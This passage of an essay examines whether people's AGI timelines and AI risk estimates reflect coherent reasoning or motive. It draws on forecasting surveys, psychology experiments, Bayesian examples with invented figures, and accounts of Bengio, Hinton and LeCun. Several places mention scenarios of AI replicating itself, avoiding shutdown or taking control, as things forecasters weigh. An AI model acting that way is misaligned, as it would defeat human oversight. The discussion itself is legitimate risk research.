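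In the 2022 tournament, teams gave two kinds of reason for low risk. Some doubted that advanced AI would arrive in time, because making models larger might stop improving them or because earlier forecasts of advanced AI had failed. Others argued that AI would struggle to reach people in remote places, that it would have no ill intent, that humans would defend themselves, or that nobody would give it control of critical systems. AI progress since then has weakened the doubts about arrival much more than the other arguments. But Hadshar summarizes what whole teams wrote, so we can't tell whether anyone who relied on the first kind of reason in 2022 has since switched to the second.

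Even if someone did switch from saying AGI was nearly impossible to saying it would be safe, they might not be rationalizing. A person who thinks AGI is nearly impossible has no need to work out whether it would be safe. When it starts to look likely, they think about safety for the first time and may find a good argument. The fact that they hadn't mentioned the argument before isn't enough to call it a rationalization.

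An earlier estimate of conditional risk is much better evidence than a list of earlier reasons. If Tom said in 2022 that AGI would have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, that estimate already reflected what he knew about remote islands and off switches. To justify saying 2% now, he needs to have learned something since, perhaps that new models are easier to control than he expected. He should also be able to explain why he learned it only when his capability forecast failed.

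One of the skeptics in the 2023 collaboration, James, gave this kind of explanation in advance. He wrote that a finding that AI could replicate and avoid shutdown probably wouldn't lead to disaster, because AI might only barely have these abilities, nothing in the question required it to harm anyone, and people would respond by strengthening their safeguards. If an evaluator does report such a finding and James remains unconcerned, nobody can accuse him of inventing his reasons afterwards.

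### When progress disappointed worried people

People who expect AGI soon should lower their forecasts when AI falls short of them. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) gives an example from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who is worried about AI risk. Greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant that by August AI would succeed about half the time on METR test tasks that take a person eight hours. By then, this clearly hadn't happened. Greenblatt accepted that progress had been somewhat faster than the historical rate, but not much faster and without any very large jumps.

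He didn't explain the miss away, which counts against the simple story that worried people notice only signs of fast progress. But the length of task that AI could complete was growing faster, doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with every 185 days in 2024. Someone with coherent beliefs could lower their probability of the fastest scenario and still expect AGI fairly soon.

When AI progress slows, a coherent person's estimate of the risk by 2100 might hardly change. Someone who is 95% sure that AGI will arrive this century would be almost as sure after moving their forecast from 2029 to 2032, and the delay would give people only slightly longer to prepare. Their estimate of the risk by 2030 should fall more, so that is the more useful estimate to ask about. A worried person who had put that risk at 10%, and kept it there after moving their AGI forecast to 2032, would need to explain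 why.

The concerned participants of 2023 said what would lower their estimates of the risk by 2100. Their median estimate would be 10% if yearly corporate investment in AI fell to a quarter of its 2021 level, and an implied 26% if it didn't. If nobody had found the three replication abilities by the end of 2030, the median would drop only slightly, to about 23%. The AI boom has kept the first condition from being met, and the deadline for the second is four years away.

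Participants' predictions of how they would revise their risk estimates seem to be an imperfect guide. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that the concerned participants often hadn't expected new AI policies to affect their estimates much. Within two months, several had lowered those estimates substantially because policymakers were paying more attention.

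## Which belief came first

The forecasts of 2022 and 2023 show how people's beliefs changed as AI improved, but most forecasters already had views on both capability and risk by then. Another way to look for a motive is to find out which view they formed first. Someone who doubted that AGI would arrive and then concluded that the danger was small looks coherent, but if they dismissed the danger before they began to doubt AGI, the doubt looks motivated, as if they had adopted it to support a conclusion they already held.

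This test would probably misclassify Tom as a case of coherent belief. He first said that chatbots can't really think, and he gave his low risk estimate later. But both came from an earlier fear that he never mentioned.

People also form opinions in whatever order subjects come up. Someone who saw *The Terminator* at twelve may have had a view on killer machines for decades before forming one on the pace of AI research.

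### Reasoning backward from a low risk

The rules of probability don't require anyone to start with AGI. A person can work out the chance that AGI arrives and causes a catastrophe in either direction:

P(A and C) = P(A) × P(C|A) = P(C) × P(A|C)

Suppose Ingrid gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving this century and a 90% chance of causing a catastrophe if it does. She thinks no weaker AI could cause one, so her overall risk estimate is 45%. She then looks at how long humanity has survived and how often people have wrongly predicted the end of the world, and decides the risk must be nearer 1%.

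Ingrid used to put 45% on AGI with a catastrophe, 5% on AGI without a catastrophe, and 50% on no AGI. If she now puts only 1% on a catastrophe, the other 99% has to be split between the last two outcomes. As long as her new evidence doesn't favor either of them, she should keep their old ratio of 1:10, which gives 9% to AGI without a catastrophe and 90% to no AGI. Her probability of AGI then falls from 50% to 10%, the sum of 1% and 9%.

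Ingrid has the same numbers as Marta and Tom. She judged the risk first and doubted AGI second, but this was coherent because she was almost sure that AGI would be deadly, so a reason to expect no catastrophe was also a reason to expect no AGI. Her evidence may be weaker than she thinks, since no species survives to observe its own extinction and the earlier false alarms weren't about AGI. She would then be mistaken, but that wouldn't show that her reasoning was motivated.

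The same argument can't justify Tom's answers.

| | Chance of AGI | Chance of catastrophe given AGI | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ingrid at first | 50% | 90% | 45% |
| Ingrid after her revision | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Tom without his fear | 50% | 10% | 5% |
| Tom after a coherent revision | 48% | 2% | 1% |
| Tom's actual answers | 10% | 10% | 1% |

Even if Tom had found a good reason to lower the overall risk to 1%, his forecast of AGI should have fallen only to about 48%. He thought AGI would probably be safe, so the absence of a catastrophe would be only weak evidence that AGI had not arrived. He should have made nearly all of the change by lowering his conditional risk, which he left at 10%.

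The order in which a person formed two beliefs can help distinguish motivated reasoning from coherent belief if the second belief changed by more than the first one justifies. To check this, a researcher needs to know how risky the person already thought AI would be at different levels of capability. Order can also help if the person formed the first belief without any relevant evidence. If someone dismissed AI catastrophe before knowing anything about it, that opinion gave them no reason to change any other. But people rarely start with no evidence. Most predictions of doom have been wrong, and someone who knows only that has a weak reason to doubt the next one.

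The order test would also be unfair to many worried people. A student might first hear about AI at a talk on extinction, become frightened, and only later decide that AGI is close. Suppose she started with the estimates Tom would have given without his fear, 50% for AGI and 5% for overall risk, and the talk gave her good reason to raise the risk estimate to 20%. Reasoning back from risk to AGI, she should raise her AGI forecast to about 58%. She would need other evidence about AGI to raise it to 95%.

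### Judgments that drift toward a verdict

Beliefs can influence each other in both directions even when people don't seem to care which conclusion is right. Holyoak and Simon (1999), in *Bidirectional Reasoning in Decision Making by Constraint Satisfaction*, asked students to judge an invented lawsuit. An investor called Smith had posted a negative message online about a software company, Quest, which soon went bankrupt and sued him for libel. The two sides disagreed on six points, including whether the message was true, why Smith had posted it, and whether the Internet was more like a newspaper, which libel law covered, or a telephone system, which it didn't.

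Before hearing about the case, the students rated similar claims one at a time, on a scale from −5 to 5. Their answers to different questions were mostly unrelated. They then read the case, gave a verdict and rated the arguments again. In the main analysis, 26 of them sided with Quest and 22 with Smith, so the case was close. Yet three-quarters chose one of the top two levels of confidence in their verdict.

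By then the students' opinions had become consistent with one another. At first, the students who later sided with Quest averaged 0.37 (positive scores favor Quest), and those who later sided with Smith averaged −0.20. Afterward, the averages were 1.42 and −1.56. Students who liked the newspaper comparison had initially tended, if anything, to like the telephone comparison too. After the verdict, those who liked one strongly tended to reject the other.

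Holyoak and Simon told 30 of the students to hold off on a verdict until another judge had ruled in a related case, and asked for their ratings in the meantime. Those ratings already showed nearly all of the shift, so the students weren't just defending a decision they had made. Six of the 30 later switched sides, which suggests that they hadn't made up their minds.

In another experiment, some students read that Smith had a history of harming companies, and others that he had a history of honest criticism. In the first group, 78% sided with Quest, compared with 28% in the second. The first group was also more likely to think that his message was unfounded and had caused the bankruptcy. Some of this is sensible, because a man with a record of libel is more likely to have written something false. But views on whether the Internet resembles a newspaper also tended to shift, even though Smith's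 character has no bearing on that question. That shift was too small in this experiment to rule out chance.

Holyoak and Simon call the result coherence, meaning that a person's judgments all support the same side. Such judgments can violate the rules of probability. If a student rates an argument more highly because it fits the verdict, and then becomes surer of the verdict because of that higher rating, the student has counted the same evidence twice.

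The students had no obvious stake in who won, although they may have wanted the comfort of a clear answer. *The Redux of Cognitive Consistency Theories*, a follow-up study with another legal case, found similar shifts among people with different attitudes. When participants changed their preferred decision, their view of the facts changed to match.

The same thing could easily happen with AI. Someone who reads a few exaggerated warnings may start to think AI is overhyped. Arguments that progress will stall then seem a little stronger, and so do arguments that AGI would be easy to control. Low capability forecasts would then go with low conditional risk, even if a wish for AI to be safe played no part. Multiplication can't explain this part of the correlation. A worried person could drift in the other direction in the same way.

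### Measuring which belief moves

Dated public statements are the simplest evidence of which belief someone held first, because nobody can revise them afterward. But they exist mainly for prominent people, who may have reasons not to say everything they think.

For everyone else, researchers could repeat the same survey. The usual way to analyze such data is a cross-lagged panel model, which tests whether each belief helps to predict later changes in the other:

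later risk estimate = a × earlier risk estimate + b × earlier capability forecast

later capability forecast = c × earlier capability forecast + d × earlier risk estimate

If b is large and d is close to zero, capability forecasts seem to drive risk estimates. If d is large and b is close to zero, people seem to decide about the danger first.

Hamaker, Kuiper and Grasman (2015), in *A critique of the cross-lagged panel model*, showed that the model can find influence where there is none if people differ in some stable way. Suppose each person has a fixed outlook, such as a view of how fast the world changes, and their capability forecast and risk estimate both reflect that outlook plus some random variation, but neither affects the other. A person's earlier risk estimate is then an imperfect guide to their outlook, and their earlier capability forecast adds information about it. The capability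 forecast therefore helps to predict the later risk estimate even though it didn't cause it.

The method can even seem to show which belief drives the other. If the outlook has a variance of 1, and the random part has a variance of 0.5 for capability answers and 2 for risk answers, b is about 0.57 and d is about 0.14. A researcher might conclude that capability forecasts drive risk estimates, but b is larger only because people's answers about risk vary more at random.

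Hamaker and colleagues offer an alternative model that separates stable differences between people from changes within each person. The objection has held up well, and Lucas (2023) later published *Why the Cross-Lagged Panel Model Is Almost Never the Right Choice*. A panel such as LEAP could provide the data for the better model by asking the same people both questions at least three times. But if both beliefs changed within the same few weeks, perhaps after a new AI system came out, surveys a year apart would not show which changed first.

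An experiment could avoid some of these problems by asking a random half of participants about capability first and the other half about risk first. People with settled, coherent views should answer the same either way. If people asked about risk first give lower capability forecasts, thinking about the danger must affect those forecasts, though this wouldn't reveal how anyone formed their views years ago.

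Researchers could learn more by changing one belief and measuring the effect on the other. Suppose a random half of participants read about a reliable new way of keeping AI under control, which costs almost nothing and won't affect how fast companies build AI. A coherent person should lower their conditional risk estimate and leave their capability forecast unchanged. Someone like Tom, who doubts AGI because it frightens him, would have less need to doubt it, so his capability forecast should rise. The drift that Holyoak and Simon found would probably lower the forecast, because "AGI is safe" and "AGI is far off" belong to the same side of the argument. These two effects might cancel out in a mixed sample, so researchers would need to ask participants beforehand how much the idea of AGI frightens them.

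Researchers could also tell different participants that different policies would follow from AGI, as the experiments on solution aversion did with climate change. The passages that Field randomly assigned barely changed anyone's opinions, so they can't show whether changing one belief changes the other.

### Yoshua Bengio

In his 2023 essay *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, the leading AI researcher Yoshua Bengio describes how he became worried about AI. He had read a draft of Stuart Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible* and understood its argument that an AI's behavior might not match what people intend. But he thought human-level AI was "decades to centuries away", so the danger seemed distant, and he kept trying to make AI better at reasoning.

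When ChatGPT came out in late 2022, he first looked for its failures and found some. Within a month or two he was impressed. GPT-4 then reasoned better, apparently without any fundamental change in design. He had also been working on a method that might close the remaining gap. He changed his estimate for human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence. His concern grew gradually over the winter and spring of 2023. He then read more about AI safety and concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable.

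On this account, his capability forecast changed first and his view of the risk followed, as we would expect if his beliefs were coherent. His conditional risk estimate may also have risen after he started reading, but it is hard to be sure because he had known the main argument for years and may have just begun to pay attention to it.

The same essay contains evidence of motivated reasoning. Bengio says he had been "somehow looking the other way", and that it is painful for researchers to consider that their work might be destructive, because they want to see themselves as good. His search for ChatGPT's failures looks a lot like the stricter tests people apply to unwelcome news, although any researcher would want to find a new system's weak points. His old estimate of decades to centuries was common in the field and fitted the poor performance of his lab's systems, but it was also convenient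 for someone who loved his work. The order in which his beliefs changed in 2023 can't show how much that convenience influenced his estimate before then.

Bengio's later accounts put more weight on feelings. In *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, a 2025 talk, he again says that ChatGPT made him realize AI was moving faster than he had expected. But he adds that he didn't take the safety arguments seriously until he thought about the future of his children and grandchild, and that love made him change course. In *AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio says he's found a fix*, an interview with Goldman (2026), he uses the term "motivated cognition" for how people at AI companies avoid thoughts that threaten their self-image, and says he experienced the same thing with his own research.

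The 2023 essay also mentions his grandchild, but only after explaining the new estimate. Someone who read only the interview would think that a feeling had overcome a motive, while the first half of the essay alone would suggest that he had changed his forecast in response to evidence. Both could be true, since the evidence may have made the danger seem close enough for him to think about his family.

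Bengio doesn't seem to have wanted to conclude that AI was dangerous. He wrote in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* that he would really like to be convinced there was no need to worry. Goldman reports that by January 2026 he had become more optimistic "by a big margin", because he thought his team could build AI without hidden goals. He hadn't lowered his view of AI's abilities, which he said had progressed exponentially. His view of the risk could therefore change without his capability forecast changing, as it should when the news is about safety. But the good news came from his own research, which gave him a new motive to be hopeful.

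That September he told AFP that humanity was "losing control" of AI (RTL Today's *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP* (2026)). He may have become more pessimistic again, or he may have always thought that a solution existed but companies weren't using it.

### Geoffrey Hinton

The evidence about Geoffrey Hinton is better in one respect, because a journalist recorded his views before he changed his mind. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) describes a meeting at the Royal Society where Hinton told the philosopher Nick Bostrom that he expected AI "no sooner than 2070". He also expected political systems to use it to terrorize people. When the reporter asked whether people could control such an AI, Hinton replied that less intelligent things didn't have a good record of controlling more intelligent ones.

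Geoffrey Hinton had long believed that computer models weren't as powerful as the human brain, according to MIT Sloan. In 2023 he left Google and began to warn of an existential threat. He told MIT Technology Review that he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether AI would become more intelligent than people (quoted in Fortune, 2023). He now thought it was very close. Rothman (2023), in *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built*, reports that Hinton became more uneasy the more he used ChatGPT, and that he was astonished when it explained a pun he had made about Fox News.

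Hinton's doubts about control were therefore at least eight years old when his capability forecast changed. He told Rothman that nobody knew how to stop AIs from wanting to take control, which is close to what he had said in 2015. If he held that view throughout, moving the date in his forecast from after 2070 to the near future would be enough to make a distant worry urgent, as we would expect if his beliefs were coherent.

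However, Hinton gave no probabilities in 2015, and a few remarks at the end of a conference aren't a precise record of his beliefs. Doubting that people could control AI is also different from thinking it would probably kill them. And he was never much like Tom, because he didn't claim that AI would be safe. When Bostrom asked why he was doing the research, he said that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". Hinton wanted to continue his work and did so without denying the danger, although putting the date after 2070 may have made that easier.

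### The trouble with conversion stories

Nearly everything we know about the order of Bengio's beliefs comes from his memory. Holyoak and Simon tested how well people remember their earlier opinions by asking students to write down their original ratings about half an hour after giving them. Students who had sided with Quest remembered an average of 0.16, when it had been −0.10. Those who had sided with Smith remembered −0.81 instead of −0.34. Students' current opinions were the best single predictor of what they remembered, better than their original opinions.

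If memory works in a similar way over several years, people who now worry about AI should remember having been more worried than they were, and people who now dismiss it should remember having always found it unconvincing. Bengio's story doesn't fit this neatly, because he admits to a large change. But a sharp contrast between before and after makes a better conversion story than months of confusion. It is even harder to remember which of two beliefs changed first if both changed in the same few months. TIME reported in 2023 that Bengio took all winter and much of the spring to adjust intellectually and emotionally.

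Converts are also an unusual group, and studying only them would leave out people like Yann LeCun. He shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, with Bengio and Hinton and has watched the same progress, but he hasn't become worried. An interview by Forlini (2026) is headlined *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. LeCun's case for low risk doesn't depend on AI staying weak, so better AI gives him less reason to change his mind.

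Suppose that 100 researchers think the risk is low. Forty are like Marta and doubt only that AGI will arrive, 40 are like Sam and think it would be safe, and 20 are like Tom. AI then improves faster than anyone expected, and 30 of the Martas and 5 of the Toms become worried and write about it. If someone read all 35 essays and could tell the Martas from the Toms, they would find that 86% of the writers were Martas, compared with 40% of the original group. In practice the reader couldn't tell them apart, because a Tom who gave in would also say that he first accepted that AGI was coming and then saw the danger.

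We hear less from people who have stopped worrying about AI. It makes the news when a famous scientist suddenly starts to fear AI, but people who lose that fear have little reason to write about it. Some may have found good evidence that AI is safer than they thought, and others may just have grown tired of being afraid.

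## Weighing the evidence and the relevance of motive

Conversion stories are weak evidence on their own, but a researcher could combine the order in which someone formed their beliefs with how risky they think AGI would be if it arrived and how they respond to news about AI. Suppose Priya thinks that AGI is unlikely and that the overall risk is small. She may doubt only that AGI will arrive, like Marta. She may honestly believe that intelligence gives little power, like Nora, which lowers both her capability forecast and her estimate of the risk if AGI arrives. Or she may doubt AGI because the danger frightens her, like Tom.

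### What each explanation predicts

Here is what a researcher would expect to see in each case.

| What the researcher looks at | Capability doubts alone | Honest common cause | Motive | What it can separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk estimate when Priya supposes that AGI arrives | Rises to about what people who expect AGI say | Rises, but stays below theirs | Could do either | Capability doubts from a common cause |
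| Trust in a message that AI did better or worse than she guessed, from a source equally likely to be right or wrong | Same for both messages | Same for both messages | Higher for "worse" | Motive from each of the others |
| Conditional risk after AI beats her forecasts | Stays the same | Rises | May fall | All three from one another |
| Capability forecast after she dismisses the danger | Falls no further than the dismissal justifies | Falls no further than the dismissal justifies | Falls further | Motive from each of the others |

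An honest skeptic like Nora should raise her estimate of the risk given AGI when AI makes surprising progress. She was 90% sure that intelligence confers little power, and she put the risk at 5.7% if AGI arrived by 2035. Surprising progress is evidence against her belief, and if her confidence in it fell to 50%, her estimate should rise to about 9.2%. Marta doesn't hold that belief, so her estimate should stay at 10%.

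If people's answers contained no noise, the message test would be enough to identify Tom, and the supposition question would then be enough to tell Marta from Nora. Real answers are noisy, so the other evidence helps. The order of beliefs is probably the least reliable evidence, because the drift toward one side that Holyoak and Simon found could also push a capability forecast too far in someone with no stake in the answer.

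So far, researchers have mostly asked the supposition question. The answers in 2023 showed that most of the skeptics had some reason for their low estimates other than doubt about powerful AI, but they didn't show whether the skeptics held that reason honestly. Nobody seems to have tried the message test on beliefs about AI.

### A calculation with invented numbers

Suppose Priya gives three suspicious-looking results. Her risk estimate stays low when she assumes that AGI arrives, she trusts "worse" more than "better", and her capability forecast fell too far after she dismissed the danger. The percentages below are made up to show the method. The starting probabilities come from the earlier example of 100 unworried researchers, and the next three rows give the chance of each result for each kind of person.

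| | Capability doubts alone | Honest common cause | Motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Risk estimate stays low when she supposes AGI | 10% | 80% | 40% |
| Trusts "worse" more than "better" | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| Capability forecast fell too far after she dismissed the danger | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| Probability after all three results | 3.7% | 29.6% | 66.7% |

To compare motive with a common cause, the researcher multiplies the likelihood ratios. The ratio is 40/80, or 1/2, for the supposition question and 60/20, or 3, for each of the other two results. Their product is 4.5, which raises the odds from 1:2 to 2.25:1 in favor of motive. When motive is compared with capability doubts alone, the ratios are 4, 3 and 3. Their product is 36, which raises the odds from 1:2 to 18:1. Overall, the probability that Priya has a motive rises from 20% to 67%.

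Her answer to the supposition question favored an honest common cause over motive. She stayed calm even when told to imagine AGI, and people with a general belief that makes AI seem safe should answer like that more often than people like Tom. A hostile observer might have taken her calm as proof of denial.

The 67% is probably too high. Multiplying the ratios assumes that, among people with the same kind of reasons, one suspicious result doesn't make another more likely. But suppose Priya has no motive and has distrusted AI companies for years. In the message test, she guesses a number close to what the companies have claimed, then thinks again and trusts the message that AI did worse. Because of the same distrust, she had first dismissed the companies' warnings of catastrophe and later discounted what they said about AI's abilities. Her distrust would then have caused both results.

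In the extreme case, everyone who gives one of these two results also gives the other. The order of Priya's beliefs then adds no evidence beyond the message test, so the researcher should multiply by 3 only once. The probability of motive drops from 67% to 40%, and an honest common cause becomes the most likely explanation, at 53%.

Researchers could reduce this problem by asking people how much they trust AI companies, then comparing only those who trust them equally. They could also replace the invented percentages in the table with measured ones by telling a random half of participants that AGI would lead to a policy those participants hate. They would then know which half had an extra motive, and could count how often people in each half gave one suspicious result and how often they gave several. A motive created in an experiment may work differently from a fear that someone has had for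 years, but measuring its effects would still be better than guessing.

### People who are both coherent and motivated

The calculation treats everyone as one of three types, which is convenient but unrealistic. Tom is a mixture, since his fear biased his capability forecast but his final beliefs are coherent. It therefore makes more sense to ask how much of his low estimate comes from each process than to ask whether he is coherent or motivated.

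Suppose Carla, who put the overall risk at 40%, is certain that AGI will arrive, and no motive affects her estimates. Her risk estimate is 40 times Tom's 1%. Without his fear, Tom would have given AGI a 50% chance, half of Carla's figure, and his conditional risk of 10% is a quarter of hers. These honest differences make his risk estimate 8 times lower than Carla's, and his fear lowers it by another factor of 5. On a logarithmic scale, motive therefore accounts for about 44% of the gap between them. A survey would show that Tom's capability forecast is a tenth of Carla's, but not that honest doubt accounts for a factor of 2 and fear for a factor of 5.

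Even if researchers found that most people have a motive, its effect could be small. The political bias that Thaler measured had a likelihood ratio of 1.45. A bias that strong, acting once, would lower a 50% forecast of AGI only to 41%. It would have to act six times in the same direction to move Tom from 50% to 10%, and about 14 times to produce the gap between the skeptics and the concerned participants of 2023. Biases can add up over years of reading, so one might explain a disagreement that large, but finding it in the laboratory wouldn't show that it does.

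### Causes and reasons

If researchers proved that fear had lowered Tom's forecast, that would not change when AGI will arrive. Rejecting a claim only because of where the belief came from is what philosophers call the genetic fallacy. In *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, Kahane (2011) gives the example of a suggestion that Karl Marx's views on alienation came from a painful skin disease said to cause self-loathing. Even if that were true, anyone seeking to reject Marx's claims would need to find flaws in the reasons he gave.

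C. S. Lewis named a common version of this mistake "Bulverism" in a 1941 essay. A Bulverist assumes that someone is wrong and then explains how they came to be wrong. Its imaginary founder, Ezekiel Bulver, was five when he heard his father argue that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. His mother replied that his father only said so because he was a man, and Bulver concluded that he could dismiss an argument without refuting it.

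Lewis compares the right method to checking a bank balance. If a man thinks he has plenty of money, others have to go through his accounts, rather than study his psychology, to find out whether this is wishful thinking. His psychology becomes relevant only if the sums are wrong, when his wishes may help to explain the error. In a passage that appears in A Pilgrim in Narnia's *The Words C.S. Lewis Made Up* (2017), Lewis describes a reason as a special kind of cause, and complains that Bulverists think they have reasons while their opponents have only causes.

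The philosopher Roger White (2010) starts from a similar point in *You just believe that because*. He imagines believing that a friend's new baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen. The memory helps cause the belief and is also a good reason for it. Similarly, "you only expect AGI late because you've watched so many AI projects fail" describes a cause that is also evidence. "You only expect AGI late because you're scared" describes a cause that isn't evidence, since Tom's fear would be just as strong if AGI were two years away.

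Kahane turns this difference into an argument with two premises. The first is that a certain process explains why someone holds a belief. The second is that the process is "off track", meaning it doesn't follow the truth, as when someone decides what to believe by tossing a coin. If both premises are true, the person's belief is unjustified, or at least becomes so once they learn this. Kahane counts motivated reasoning as off track, and gives the example of a doting mother who would admire her son whether he did one thing or its exact opposite.

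A process that doesn't track the truth discredits a belief only if it explains the belief so fully that it leaves no room for one that does. Almost any belief has some irrelevant causes. Kahane points out that Einstein might never have gone into physics if he had been a better musician, which doesn't count against relativity. Someone can also adopt a belief for a bad reason and later find good reasons to keep it. But if their wishes also shaped how they judged those later reasons, they are only rationalizing.

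Tom's forecast doesn't fully meet Kahane's condition, because his fear explains only why he says 10% and not 50%. His evidence accounts for the rest. If he found out how his fear had affected his forecast, he should go back to about 50% rather than start again from nothing. That would raise his overall risk estimate to 5%, still well below Carla's.

### Forecasts and arguments

Motive matters when we have to rely on someone's judgment because we can't check it. Anyone can check the balance of Lewis's bank customer by adding up the accounts, but there is no such check on an estimate of the chance of AGI by 2050, so governments and journalists often ask several experts and average their answers. This treats each forecast as testimony, which is worth less if the expert would have said the same thing whatever the evidence was.

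Suppose an adviser consults ten experts, five of whom put the probability of AGI at 10% and five at 60%, for an average of 35%. The adviser suspects the low forecasters of wishful thinking, tests them and drops two, which raises the average to 41%. But if the same test would also have caught two of the high forecasters, dropping all four would have left the average at 35%, so testing only the low forecasters has biased the result. If the adviser can estimate how far each expert's motive has shifted their forecast, correcting the forecasts would be better than dropping them, because even a biased expert usually knows something.

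Motive matters much less when the reasons for a forecast are published. Whether or not Narayanan and Kapoor hope that AI will spread as slowly as electricity did, readers of "AI as Normal Technology" can look up the history of electricity and judge whether software spreads the way electric motors did.

A motive can still help readers decide what to check. People who want a conclusion may leave out evidence against it, and readers can't assess evidence that isn't there. A reader who suspects that an author wants AI to be safe could check whether the author has left out technologies that spread quickly. Serious omissions would weaken the argument equally whether they were motivated or accidental.

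Many published cases about AI risk include both an argument and a probability. An author might list several ways in which AI could escape control and then put the risk at 20%. Readers can check the list, but the step from the list to 20% rather than 5% is largely intuition. Kahane thinks information about the origin of a belief matters most when no further reasons can be given and only intuition is left. He is writing about moral beliefs, but the point seems to apply here too. It would be sensible to ignore the author's motives when judging the list and to consider them when deciding how much to trust the 20%.

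### When it is fair to call someone biased

Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, asks when we can discount someone's opinion because of bias. Ballantyne rejects inferring that an opponent is biased on the grounds that our own view is correct and only bias could explain how someone intelligent and well informed got it wrong. The objection is that this reasoning would let anyone dismiss all disagreement, even from people who know more than they do. Someone who infers that skeptics are in denial *because* AGI is obviously close makes this mistake.

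A better method is to discount someone's opinion only for a reason that doesn't depend on who is right. Ballantyne borrows an example from the philosopher David Christensen. You are at a school music contest and think that Kirsten played much better than Aksel. The man next to you thinks the opposite, and then you learn that he is Aksel's father. You can discount his opinion because fathers tend to be biased about their children, which you would know even if you had slept through the performances. But if he also judges music contests for a living and has been trained to avoid favoritism, you may be wrong to discount it. Ballantyne calls this kind of background an "enlightening" factor, and thinks we rarely look for such factors in people who disagree with us. For example, a superforecaster may dislike the idea of an AI catastrophe, but also has years of practice at making forecasts and finding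 out when they were wrong.

We also see bias more readily in others than in ourselves, a tendency that research described by Ballantyne calls the "bias blind spot". People judge others by their behavior but judge themselves by introspection, which usually doesn't reveal bias. Disagreement also leads people to accuse each other of bias. In one study, students who opposed the American president's decision to invade Iraq attributed it more to self-interest than students who supported it did. Ballantyne compares someone who feels unbiased to a pilot at high altitude who may be short of oxygen. Her calculations will seem fine to her either way, so she needs an oxygen meter to find out, and checking them again won't help.

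Both Tom and anyone who accuses him of bias are in the pilot's position. Ballantyne concludes that dismissing our opponents as biased is justified less often than we would like, and that we should therefore be less confident in many of our controversial opinions.

### Charges that anyone can reverse

Many people in the AI debate object to charges of motive because either side can easily make them against the other. In one online discussion, a commenter rejected the idea that self-interest explains why AI experts gave higher risk estimates than superforecasters. The commenter argued that one could just as easily say AI developers benefit from playing down the danger, since this protects their profits and wins them public admiration, and that the same kind of explanation could be applied to nuclear war or climate change. The commenter accepted that motivated reasoning might explain part of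 the gap but wanted further evidence.

A longer argument followed an essay by the founders of Mechanize, a company that works to speed up AI. The essay criticized a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who warn that advanced AI could kill everyone. One commenter suspected the founders of motivated reasoning because they had so much money at stake. Another replied that MIRI paid Yudkowsky and Soares well too, and would probably lose its funding if they announced that the risk was low. Others thought the comparison was unfair, since both men could earn as much elsewhere, while a successful AI company could make its founders extremely rich.

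Matthew Barnett, one of Mechanize's founders, commented that he had been publicly skeptical of arguments for AI risk since at least 2023, before he had any plan to start the company. Yudkowsky commented that a donor had once given him cryptocurrency partly so that he would feel free to change his mind, and that he had already changed MIRI's mission twice. But another commenter pointed out that motivated reasoning is largely self-deception. People may give up a lot of money to protect their self-image, so showing that someone's views lose them money doesn't prove that they are unbiased.

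That may well be true, but it makes the original charge almost impossible to refute. Anyone making the charge can say that Barnett believes his views for the money if they make him money, and for his self-image if they cost him money. They could say either thing just as easily about Yudkowsky.

Some people try to settle the matter by comparing the motives on each side. One commenter with a background in research on cognitive biases listed reasons why worried people might want to believe in doom, including loyalty to their group and the wish to be proved right. But the commenter thought that most worried people love technology and would be delighted to hear that AGI was safe, so motivated reasoning probably lowers risk estimates more than it raises them. This is a reasonable guess about people like Bengio, who said he would like to be convinced that he needn't worry. However, the commenter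 relied partly on noticing a personal temptation to overrate arguments for safety, and research on the bias blind spot suggests that people miss much of their own bias when they introspect.

A charge of motive is much harder to turn back on the accuser when it predicts a specific pattern of answers. In the message test, motivated skeptics should favor "worse" and motivated worriers should favor "better", so an experiment could confirm both predictions, only one, or neither. Kahane notes that off-track causes can produce beliefs on both sides of a dispute. If both predictions were confirmed, neither side could use the result to dismiss the other.

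Different motives should also affect people's estimates in different ways. If money is the motive, estimates should change after people gain or lose a financial stake, so a researcher could survey employees before they receive shares in an AI company and again a year later. Loyalty to a group should matter less when people answer anonymously.

Barnett's account of his earlier views is relevant to one of these predictions. If he was already skeptical in 2023, his stake in Mechanize can't be what first made him skeptical, though it could have made him more confident since. An accuser could then say that the real motive is vanity or loyalty to friends, but that would be a new charge that needs its own prediction. The accuser should make that prediction before seeing any answers and say which result would clear Barnett.
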